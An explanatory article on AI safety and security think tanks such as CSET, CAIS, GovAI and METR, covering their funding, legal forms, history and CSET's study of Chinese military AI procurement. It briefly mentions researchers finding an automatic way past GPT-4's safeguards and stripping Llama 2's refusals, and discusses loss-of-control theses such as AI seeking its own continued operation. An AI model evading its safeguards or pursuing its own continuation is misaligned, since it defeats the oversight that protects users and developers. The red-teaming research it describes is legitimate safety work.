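# Research centres and think tanks for AI safety and security policy

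## What AI safety and security research centres are and where they came from

A think tank is an organisation that produces research to inform policy decisions, usually without teaching students or selling products. Over the past decade or so, a group of think tanks and related bodies has emerged to work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their staff study what the most capable AI systems can do, how those systems might fail, how people might abuse them, and which laws or company rules could reduce the danger. They then try to get their findings to the officials and executives who decide on those laws and rules.

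Two of the best known are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), in San Francisco. CSET's analysts study patents, publications and Chinese military purchasing records. CAIS employs machine-learning researchers, whose work includes writing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score and compare AI models.

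### Five kinds of institution

CSET (2025) describes itself as a policy research organisation within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service that gives decision-makers "data-driven analysis" of what new technologies mean for security. Its founders took offices near the Capitol because they wanted to deal directly with lawmakers.

Independent research charities do comparable work outside universities. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which has offices in Washington and London, calls itself a think tank. Its researchers publish papers and write custom analysis for governments and companies. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is also a charity, though its work is closer to engineering. It says its mission is to conduct safety research, build the field of safety researchers, and advocate safety standards.

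A campaign organisation tries to get particular laws passed or candidates elected, and does research, if at all, only to further those goals. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It sends money to one nonpartisan, one Democratic and one Republican political action committee (PAC), a type of US organisation that raises and spends money on elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

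Outside evaluators test or review a company's AI models or safety claims without being part of the company. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies AI agents, which carry out computer tasks by themselves, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. This work depends on access that only the developers can give. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

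Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

| Kind of body | Example | Legal form | Main product | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University policy centre | CSET | Part of Georgetown University | Data-based studies of technology and security | US officials and legislators |
| Independent research charity | CAIS | 501(c)(3) charity | Safety research, benchmarks, courses | AI researchers and developers |
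| Campaign organisation | Public First Action | 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation | Advocacy and election funding | Voters and politicians |
| Outside evaluator | METR | 501(c)(3) charity | Tests of AI agents, risk assessments | AI companies, governments, the public |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department | Tests of frontier models, risk research | Ministers and officials |

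The table groups organisations by their main activity rather than their legal status, so CAIS and METR are in different groups even though they belong to the same tax category. Money and people also move between different types of organisation. The UK institute is one of METR's funders, and former GovAI fellows have worked at the UK institute, the EU's AI Office, OpenAI, Anthropic and CSET.

### Charities and their lobbying arms

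American tax law explains why one centre may appear under two names. Section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code covers charities, and section 501(c)(4) covers social welfare organisations. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that a charity may not campaign for or against candidates and may lobby only a little. A social welfare organisation may lobby without limit, and may campaign as long as that is not its primary activity. However, it is at a disadvantage in fundraising. Donors can often deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income, but they can never deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4), according to the legal publisher Nolo.

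By default, the limit on a US charity's lobbying is vague. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considers whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of the charity's activities, weighing staff and volunteer time as well as money. A charity that fails this test in a single year can lose its tax exemption. Most charities can choose a numerical limit instead. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the limit as 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million a year. A centre that spends $10 million a year may therefore spend $650,000 of it on lobbying, or 6.5%. At $40 million a year, the $1 million maximum applies, which is 2.5% of the centre's spending. A charity that exceeds its limit in one year pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that does so persistently over four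 years can lose its exemption.

Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation, so a study of chip exports or a briefing for an agency official does not ordinarily count. A charity that has lost its status through lobbying may not then qualify as a 501(c)(4), according to the IRS. A centre that wants to push a bill through Congress would therefore be prudent to set up a second organisation early, keep the deductible gifts for research, and raise separate money for lobbying. CAIS set up such an organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in July 2023, according to Cause IQ, a database of US nonprofits.

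Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising, must disclose their funders, but a 501(c)(4) that gives to one can keep its own donors' names private. Transformer criticised Public First Action on this ground.

### What the two subjects cover

AI safety is the study of harm from AI systems and how to prevent it. Some of that harm is accidental, as when a system fails in conditions its designers did not foresee. Some is misuse, as when a person uses a capable model to break into a computer network. The most disputed part is loss of control, the possibility that AI systems broadly more capable than people come to pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Two theses from the early 2010s gave this worry its standard form. The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a very capable system need not be benevolent. The instrumental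 convergence thesis is that systems with quite different goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation. Neither thesis shows that a given system will be dangerous, but if both hold, good behaviour has to be designed in. The technical work of doing so is called alignment.

AI security research usually starts from an adversary. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had previously run the US intelligence community's research agency. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he said he thought policymakers were struggling with how the United States compared with other countries in skilled people, data and computer hardware, and with what AI would do to cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and weapons. Chips matter in this field because training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised ones, which are physical goods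 that governments can count and restrict. Researchers also regularly study military use. For one recent project described in CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), they went through thousands of procurement documents to see who was selling AI-related goods to China's army.

The same people study AI safety and security partly because of *Racing to the Precipice*, a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and that Sandberg (2024) describes in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Rival teams in the model can trade safety for speed, and they have reason to do so when the winner takes everything. If real projects behave like this, competition between companies or states causes accidents, and safety researchers have to understand it. Security analysts became interested in safety for a different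 reason. Matheny, speaking when CSET was new, worried less about how powerful AI systems were than about how "brittle and fragile" they were, since an enemy could fool most of them with the skills of a computer science undergraduate. A weapon that can be fooled this way is both a safety problem and a security problem.

AI safety and AI security both cover misuse, and work on it brought some people from the two fields together. A 2017 workshop in Oxford led to a widely read 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Helen Toner, one of its co-authors, joined CSET at its founding and has led it since September 2025. Funding also linked the two fields. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended the $55 million grant that launched CSET. Its partner foundation, Good Ventures, connected the grant to Open Philanthropy's existing interest in the future of AI.

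The overlap now exists within single organisations. CAIS, the charity, writes of "societal-scale risks". Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, writes of maintaining US leadership in AI and guarding against national security threats, and its list of priorities opens with chip manufacturing and the security of computing power. The fund probably chose some of this wording for a Washington audience. But the goal of US leadership is also in tension with reducing risk, because a policy that keeps one country ahead may feed the race whose dangers the Oxford model describes.

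### How the centres came to exist

Most accounts of these centres' origins come from founders or staff, and founders have good reason to describe the gap they filled as wide. Even so, the order of events is fairly clear.

AI safety and security research centres follow an older model, that of RAND. RAND, short for "research and development", began just after the Second World War as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company to connect military planning with decisions about what to research and build. It became an independent nonprofit on 14 May 1948, with the US Air Force as its only client. Its mathematicians, engineers and social scientists worked together on the same problems, and it did both classified and unclassified research, according to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*. By RAND's own account, its 1954 study of air bases moved the United States from a first-strike to a second-strike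 nuclear posture and saved the Air Force billions of dollars. Later centres inherited the ambition of having technically trained, nonpartisan outsiders change large decisions with their reports. Matheny became RAND's president in 2022.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, initially for three years. It filled a gap in academic research. Sandberg writes that funders prefer research with prestige, a track record and a home discipline, and that questions about human extinction had none of these. Much of FHI's early work concerned the ethics of human enhancement, and AI was not its main subject. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired its first technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and had about 40 staff at its peak.

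Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who worked there, blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and reports that getting one approved small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails. He admits that his account is not unbiased, and it doesn't include the faculty's side.

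GovAI grew partly out of FHI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe started a research group at Yale in 2016 and moved to Oxford the next year to set up a governance programme at FHI. According to Sandberg, the reasoning was that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, since somebody would still have to get companies and governments to use it. The programme became FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021. Sandberg again blames bureaucracy for the departure. A more immediate cause was that the AI company DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior job, and Oxford would not allow a dual appointment. GovAI did not announce a permanent office in Washington until November 2026, when it also planned to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens (GovAI, 2026).

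Other founders thought the neglected problem was the harm AI was already doing. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017, and the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018. Researchers at both have concentrated on issues such as biased decisions, surveillance, and the power of the companies that own the technology, rather than on human extinction or China's military.

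CSET followed, with a public announcement on 28 February 2019, the date of *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019). By its own account, CSET was the first think tank in Washington devoted entirely to security and emerging technology. Matheny said that policymakers' demand for analysis of AI had grown over the previous four years and that think tanks had not kept up. As a government official, he had himself made high-stakes decisions about new technologies, usually with less data than he wanted because time was short or he could not reach the right experts.

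The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and colleagues started the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in 2022 because they saw a shortage of safety research and people to do it. AI had advanced dramatically, but many basic safety problems remained unsolved. So besides doing its own research, CAIS runs courses, fellowships and a computing cluster for others in the field.

Governments were the last to set up such centres. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Until then, officials had relied largely on developers or outside researchers to learn what a frontier model could do, and the institutes were meant to give them their own testers. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the name. The British body became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center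 for AI Standards and Innovation.

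## Who pays for the work and what the centres fund themselves

Government institutes run on public budgets. Independent centres have to raise their own money, and much of it has come from a few foundations and rich individuals, many of whom made their fortunes in technology. Some centres pass part of this money on to outside researchers as grants, prizes or free computing time.

### How a grant works

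Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published its reasons for launching CSET, so that grant is a good example of the process. Luke Muehlhauser, a staff member, investigated the case. Open Philanthropy spoke to leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about Jason Matheny, who was to run the centre, effectively as reference checks. It then recommended $55 million over five years, according to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Open Philanthropy chooses the grants and other donors pay for them, mainly Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

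Open Philanthropy also listed its doubts. The risks of advanced AI were still speculative, so it might be too early to give officials useful advice about them. CSET might draw so much attention to AI that governments regulated it too soon. And the case for the grant depended so much on Matheny that Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support if he left. It made the grant because its approach is "hits-based", accepting many failures in the hope of a few large successes. Matheny left in 2021, but Open Philanthropy still made its second-largest grant to CSET that August.

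A funder that gives a general-support grant has most of its influence before it pays and when the grant comes up for renewal. In between, the centre can choose its own topics. When CSET announced its new funding, its next director, Dewey Murdick, said its researchers could work on what mattered most "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables".

Project grants leave a centre less room to choose its own work. Rockefeller Foundation's *Georgetown University*, a grant record, lists $250,000 to CSET for the fifteen months to February 2025, for events and research on how the federal government could use generative AI for citizens' well-being and for social and environmental problems. Some grants fall in between, such as the Hewlett Foundation's funding for CyberAI, a whole CSET programme on AI and cybersecurity, which did not specify each study. Hewlett gave $2 million for two years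 in 2019, according to Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, and added $3 million for three years in 2022.

American law does not let a private foundation earmark a grant for lobbying. Centres can also set their own conditions for funders. CSET, for example, says it takes money only from those who respect its "intellectual independence". A funder that is disappointed with a centre's work can still give its next grant to someone else.

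### CSET after its founding grants

Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to CSET, totalling $101.9 million: $55 million in January 2019, $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million over three years in August 2021. CSET put the last increase at $42 million and its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at over $100 million, or roughly $15 million to $17 million a year. Nearly all of it came from Open Philanthropy. By the time of the last increase, the funding had paid for more than 50 full-time staff and 120 reports.

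Coefficient Giving is not among the donors that CSET thanks for gifts made in 2025.

| Size of gift in 2025 | Donors |
|---|---|
| $1,000,000 or more | Craig Falls, Google.org |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | Hewlett Foundation, NobleReach Foundation, Eric Schmidt, Smith Richardson Foundation |
| $15,000 to $99,999 | Apple, Forterra, Leidos |
| $1,000 to $14,999 | Bockus Brown Family Foundation, Joel Farquhar, NVIDIA, Richard Danzig |

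A mixture of companies, foundations and individuals has replaced CSET's single founding donor. Google.org is Google's charitable arm. Leidos and Forterra sell to the US military. NVIDIA designs AI chips, and CSET studies the export of those chips. Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote a report on technological risk that Open Philanthropy cited in its case for founding the centre.

CSET publishes donation bands rather than amounts, so it is harder to tell whether the new donors have fully replaced the old money. The eleven donors below the top band can have given at most $4.4 million in total. To match the earlier average, Falls and Google.org, which are in the top band, would have had to give more than $10 million together in one year. That is possible because the top band has no ceiling, but a smaller income is at least as likely. A Hewlett grant from October 2024, for example, was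 for $275,000 over twelve months. The donor list leaves out some funding, including money left over from earlier grants and support from the National Science Foundation, a government agency, for a CSET workshop in 2025.

Companies, foundations and individuals can also support CSET by joining its membership programme, the CSET Forum, which gives them closer contact with the centre's experts than the public has. This is a steadier way to raise money from business than asking for one gift at a time.

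### CAIS and its largest funder

CAIS initially took in far more money than it spent. In 2022 it had five employees, revenue of $6.66 million and expenses of $0.82 million, according to Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*, which reproduces its tax filing. It ended the year with $5.9 million in cash. Its revenue was about $16.1 million in 2023 and $10.2 million in 2024, according to its later filings.

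One simple measure of a centre's dependence on a funder is the share of its total revenue that comes from that funder's grants. *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists all four grants that Open Philanthropy recommended to CAIS: $5.16 million in November 2022, then $1.43 million, $4.03 million and $1.87 million during 2023.

| Year | CAIS revenue | Open Philanthropy grants, by date of award | Share of revenue |
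|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6.7 million | $5.2 million | 77% |
| 2023 | $16.1 million | $7.3 million | 45% |
| 2024 | $10.2 million | None | 0% |
| All three | $33.0 million | $12.5 million | 38% |

The yearly figures for CAIS are uncertain because funders often award a grant in one year and pay it in another. They suggest that CAIS went from heavy dependence to none in two years, but Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile built from funders' tax filings, puts the $5.16 million in 2023. If CAIS counted it as revenue that year, the share for 2022 falls to zero and the share for 2023 rises to 78%. The three-year figure of 38% is more reliable because it doesn't depend on which year the payment fell in.

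The figure for 2024 is zero because Open Philanthropy had decided to stop funding CAIS. *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* calls the last payment an "exit grant", enough for about a year of operations. CAIS still raised $10.2 million the next year, so it survived the loss of its largest known funder, which is better evidence of its resilience than any ratio.

It is much less clear who took over. The grants that Grantable lists for 2024 come to $2.3 million, less than a quarter of that year's revenue. The largest, about $1.05 million, came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable accounts for other people, so the original donor is not public. Georgetown University, CSET's home, passed on $360,869 as a subaward, a share of a grant it had received from another funder. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333 for safety research. American charities do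 not have to publish the names of individual donors, and late filings may account for some of the rest. A low share for one known funder therefore does not rule out a high share for an unknown one.

The charity's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, took in $718,870 in 2023 and spent $139,139, according to Cause IQ. The charity's own revenue that year was more than twenty times the fund's.

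### GovAI, METR and RAND

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. About 60% went on people, including the fellows it hosts for three months at a time, and 20% on premises and equipment, including fitting out a new London office. Most of the rest went on contractors, events and travel. GovAI names Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as funders, along with smaller donors who give online, but it does not say how much each gave, so readers can't work out a figure like the one for CAIS from its accounts.

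METR had revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. These centres are roughly similar in size, and none is large compared with the companies it studies.

RAND is much bigger and relies heavily on contracts with US government agencies. A contract normally specifies a question, a product and a deadline, so the client has more say over the subject than the donor of a general-support grant does. But the client already wants the answer. A foundation-funded centre can study a problem that no agency has yet asked about, but it then has to find readers for the result.

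### Technology fortunes and company money

Most of the large private donors have a connection to the industry. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Moskovitz's stake in Facebook, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gives to CSET in his own name and also funds Schmidt Sciences, which supports academic and nonprofit research. The aims set out in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* include a more rigorous science of AI evaluation, and methods that new technology will not quickly make obsolete. The Hewlett Foundation's wealth came originally from Hewlett-Packard, an older computer company.

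Some of these donors also have money in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Schmidt took part in it. These investors were worried about AI, as Anthropic said it was, and they have since funded outside work on the risks that such companies create. If the companies do well, the donors will have more money to give, but strict rules could also cost them more.

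Companies also give directly, as the CSET list shows, and pool money with foundations. The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with more than $10 million for safety research and independent evaluations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, as did Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the McGovern and Packard foundations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The same four companies founded the Forum, an industry body. At first a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund, which put some distance between the companies and the researchers. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing.

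### The collapse of FTX

A centre may also have to return a grant if its donor goes bankrupt. The people managing a company's bankruptcy can try to recover gifts it made before it failed and use the money to repay creditors, which is known as a clawback. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many AI safety organisations had taken money from him or his companies.

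CAIS was among the recipients. In October 2023 FTX's new managers asked a court to help them investigate $6.5 million that CAIS had received from FTX, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. The sum was about eight times what CAIS spent in 2022 and more than the cash it held at the end of that year. It also casts further doubt on the 77% in the table, because the FTX money and Open Philanthropy's first grant add up to $11.7 million, while CAIS reported revenue of only $6.7 million for 2022. CAIS therefore cannot have counted both in full that year. If the Open Philanthropy grant arrived in 2023, FTX may have supplied nearly all of CAIS's first-year income.

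Many recipients gave money back without a lawsuit. *FTX Examiner Report*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the court-appointed examiner's findings, reports that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits. FTX's lawyers had concluded that the smallest gifts weren't worth the cost of pursuing, but according to the post, many organisations with grants under $50,000 had received demand letters. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, reported that it had returned all the money.

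The threat lasted two years, until the deadline for new claims passed in November 2024. During that time, a careful charity had to keep in reserve money it had meant to spend on research. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, another forum post, advised that grantees were probably safe after the deadline unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement to extend it. FTX's failure also left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, because it removed one of the few other donors on that scale.

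### What the centres fund themselves

CSET's analysts do most of their research in-house, but its Foundational Research Grants pay outside technical teams to work on questions about AI that could matter for national security in the long term, according to CSET's *Foundational Research Grants*. One area of interest is assurance, or establishing that a system will behave as intended. Existing methods suit systems with a narrow purpose, and researchers do not yet know how to apply them to general-purpose models.

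Researchers propose the projects in this programme. CSET's *Call for Research Ideas* describes one round, on better tools for developers releasing frontier models, in which applicants began with an expression of interest of one or two pages. Each grant was worth up to $750,000 over three to 24 months. Grantable's *Foundational Research Grants* lists a maximum of $1 million for the programme in 2025. Either sum could pay for a small team for a year or two. The programme gives CSET some influence over which technical problems university researchers take up, and gives its analysts experts to consult.

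CAIS has put more of its money into hardware. Safety experiments often require running or modifying large models on expensive chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), and few university laboratories have enough of them. CAIS gives researchers free time on a shared cluster. In 2023 the cluster had 256 NVIDIA A100 GPUs and the programme cost $2.8 million, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which draws on the charity's tax filing. More than 200 researchers used it for 63 projects, at an average of about $44,000 each, far less than a typical research grant. From this work, 36 papers were published or under review.

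In a survey, 70% of users of the Center for AI Safety's free compute cluster said that their projects would have been impossible at the same scale without it, and the other 30% said that it had sped them up considerably. People who receive something free have a reason to praise it, so the 70% is probably high. Still, the work included some well-known results. The center's *Compute Cluster* lists a method for automatically getting past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another team reduced the rate at which Meta's Llama 2 refused harmful requests to below 1%, on a budget of a few hundred dollars. An experiment that cheap did not need a large cluster, but the finding mattered to anyone deciding whether to let customers retrain a model.

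The cluster has since shrunk to 80 A100s, in ten machines of eight, according to Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster*. That is less than a third of the earlier number, and the A100 dates from 2020. Researchers can still use the cluster to test and modify many openly available models, but not to train anything close to the frontier. The programme was meant for researchers without resources, but even before the reduction, CAIS had stopped taking new outside applicants unless they already had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences.

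Schmidt Sciences also paid for SafeBench, a CAIS competition for new benchmarks that measure or help reduce risks from AI. It opened in March 2024 and gave entrants eleven months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement*. The categories were robustness (whether a system holds up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), monitoring, alignment and safety applications. Nearly 100 teams or individuals entered, and eight winners shared $250,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The top three won $50,000 each, and the other five won an average of $20,000.

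Judges award a prize after seeing the finished benchmark, so the sponsor does not have to guess which proposals will succeed, as it would with a grant. Nearly 100 pieces of work for $250,000 is a good return for the sponsor, but more than nine in ten entrants were paid nothing. A competition like this suits people who already have a salary or a university post, and does little for a researcher who needs money to start.

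## How CSET turns public data into security analysis

CSET's analysts often start from public records that few people in Washington read, such as Chinese procurement notices. Helen Toner was still interim executive director when CSET published its annual report in early 2026, and Cara LaPointe had joined as director of analysis the previous autumn. CSET had more than 50 full-time staff in 2021, and the annual report gives no newer figure. In October 2025, CSET set up an advisory board with six founding members, including Alan Estevez, a former under secretary of commerce.

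CSET has seven research teams. Applications studies how armed forces adopt AI, and CyberAI covers hacking, network defence and AI models. Governance compares laws and company policies, while Workforce tracks the supply of skilled people. Biotech studies the risks of new biological tools, and Peer Watch examines how other countries, especially China, acquire technology. The Data team maintains public tools and supplies data to the other teams.

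After the change of leadership, CSET held a strategic review and chose four priorities for 2026: the American and Chinese technology industries, responsible use of AI in US national security work, a data project called ATLAS, and the security and governance of frontier AI. CSET's August 2026 paper *Outpaced*, which falls under the second priority, examines why security approval for military software is still slow after decades of attempted reform.

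### How the contract study worked

The first priority includes CSET's best-documented recent project. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, used contract notices to find out who supplies AI to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The PLA publishes some of its awards. A typical notice gives the product, the winner and up to three bidders, and about three-quarters of those in the study also give the price. The team took notices from January 2023 to December 2024 and picked out the small fraction that concerned AI:

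1. The team searched for a long list of Chinese terms, such as "machine learning", "swarm" and "unmanned", to get a pool of candidates.
2. It ran two more word lists over the project titles. Words such as "algorithm" marked a notice as AI-related, and words such as "canteen" or "hospital" marked it as unrelated.
3. It gave each notice to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, with a standard prompt asking whether the purchase met the study's definition.
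4. Where the word lists and the model agreed, the team accepted the answer. Where they disagreed, a person read the notice and decided.
5. The team then used the same model to extract the title, price, winner and bids.

This produced 2,857 notices. The researchers checked some of the model's work by hand and judged it accurate, but they give no error rate. During sorting, people reviewed only the notices on which the two methods disagreed, so if both methods made the same mistake, only a spot check could have caught it.

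The definition of AI is also wide. It covers hardware that might carry AI, as well as "data collection, processing, or labeling". The title words that count towards including a notice include "software", "server" and "data", so some of the 2,857 purchases are probably ordinary computing.

Next, the team looked up the 439 organisations that had won at least two contracts. It used their websites and business registrations to find parent companies, and credited each subsidiary's contracts to its parent. That left 338 suppliers, which the team sorted into three groups by how they described their own ownership.

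### Who won the contracts

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Firms that report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

The first two figures for state-owned firms are derived from other numbers in McFaul and colleagues' study, which does not give them directly. State firms took about 63% of the disclosed money. Firms that report no state ownership, which McFaul and colleagues call nontraditional vendors, won nearly half of the contracts, but mostly small ones. Eleven of the fifteen suppliers with the most contracts were state firms or research institutions with long-standing ties to the military. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation won the most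 contracts, with 90. Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won at least 20.

Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and McFaul and colleagues see them as a new class of military supplier. They avoid calling these firms private and expect many to have hidden or informal ties to the state. For example, Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA a large combat drone, was founded by a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested heavily in it. It still counts as nontraditional because it does not describe itself as state-owned.

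The findings on universities may be the most useful to someone who has to approve a research partnership. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities by their links to the military. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, it had rated 29 as high or very high risk, 14 as medium or low, and eight not at all. East China Normal University, in the low-risk group, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles model their surroundings. An American university that relied only on the Australian ratings would have missed these contracts.

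The data cannot show how much AI the PLA buys. Classified contracts are missing, and the notices with prices total $535.5 million over two years, roughly a thousandth or less of China's military spending. The data also cannot establish a trend. A set of notices from the first four months of 2023 is missing, so the study compares May to December of each year, when the count rose from 1,039 to 1,249. The study reports this as a 16% increase, but it is 20%.

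The study's claim about competition is weaker than it looks. All three groups won between 61% and 63% of the contracts they bid for, which McFaul and colleagues treat as a challenge to the idea that state firms face few rivals. They warn that the notices list only the three best bids, but the comparison also includes only suppliers that had already won at least twice. It leaves out about 2,000 bidders that won nothing, which raises the success rate of whichever group they mostly belong to. If most were small new firms, the real contest is much less even.

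### What the military wanted to buy

Award notices contain little detail about the products, so *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published in the same two years. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to translate the requests into English, then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese. This first paper covers command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. CSET plans to cover robotics, satellites and chips separately.

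Many requests targeted areas where the US military is strong. The PLA wanted algorithms to pick out submarines in sonar data, track ships by combining several kinds of sensor, and work out satellites' orbits. *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET's 2021 study of earlier contracts, had already found Chinese military laboratories working on undersea surveillance. Other requests were for software to predict political unrest from news and social media, and for a system to make deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) from a library of material in at least ten languages.

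Most budgets were small and many deadlines were three to six months away, which suggests the projects were experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues do not know whether any of the products worked or whether the PLA adopted them. They also had to guess what some products were for. A tool for mapping the seabed, for example, can serve fishing, research or submarine warfare, and they assumed a military or security use because the buyer was the PLA. When they could not tell whether a space or cyber project involved AI, they usually included it. They did not count requests by type, because many were vague or fitted several categories, so phrases such as "many requests" reflect their judgement.

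Outsiders will find that judgement hard to check. The requests are no longer online, and CSET did not cite them individually because they are sensitive. It invited readers with questions to write in. By contrast, CSET released all 343 contract notices behind the 2021 study in *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* so that others could repeat the analysis. Withholding the newer documents may protect CSET's access to Chinese sources, but readers must rely on the centre's own checking.

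### Review and selective reading

Several people read each procurement study before its release. Seven people commented on the 2025 study, and Tai Ming Cheung, Scott Harold and an anonymous reviewer then assessed it. Cheung's books and papers on Chinese defence procurement are among the study's main sources, so he was well placed to spot errors in the background. The 2026 paper had eight reviewers, one of them anonymous. Matt Mahoney fact-checked both. This is more checking than most policy papers get, but it did not catch the wrong percentage, and reviewers reading a draft cannot easily tell whether a model has misclassified a few hundred notices.

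Reviewers also cannot control how people read and report a study once it is published. People who already favour sanctions against a rival state will look for reasons to impose them, and may read data about that state selectively. The 2025 study's first finding was that the old state firms still lead, but Defense One (2025), a US defence news site, gave prominence to the newer companies and Tengden's drone. A reader who saw only that account could easily conclude that start-ups now equip the Chinese military.

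The researchers warn in their study that blanket restrictions on work with Chinese universities could damage American science, and they ask for case-by-case risk assessments. In an interview described in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Sam Bresnick said there was momentum towards a "sledgehammer approach" because it was easy.

However, some of the simplification came from CSET itself. The study says it is unclear whether the pattern in the data results from military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. A month later, McFaul and Bresnick wrote in *Foreign Policy* that the policy was "no longer an aspiration in Beijing—it is a reality". CSET reprinted the line in its annual report. In the same report, Toner wrote that the contracting records let the centre assess what China will do "before they do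 it", but requests for prototypes do not support that much confidence.

The criticism is therefore partly right, but it is a poor argument for keeping the data private. Officials would otherwise rely on anecdotes or classified reports, which are even harder for outsiders to check. Comparing China's purchases with American ones would do more to prevent misreading than withholding the data. Probasco and colleagues note that many armed forces are buying similar decision-support systems, but readers cannot tell how unusual China's list is without figures for another country.

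CSET does not always encourage talk of an AI race, either. Andrew Lohn's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (September 2026), listed on CSET's *CyberAI* page, argues that winning guarantees a country no economic, social or military benefit unless the country knows how it will turn AI into an advantage.

### Maps, supply chains and translations

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory website has data tools that anyone can use. One of them, the Map of Science, groups research papers that cite each other heavily into clusters, even if they come from different disciplines. Analysts can then see which clusters are growing and which countries' researchers publish in them. Because the method does not depend on a preset list of fields, it can reveal a topic that has no name yet. But papers take time to collect citations, so a very new topic is hard to see. In 2025 CSET's Data team reworked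 the clusters to make them more coherent.

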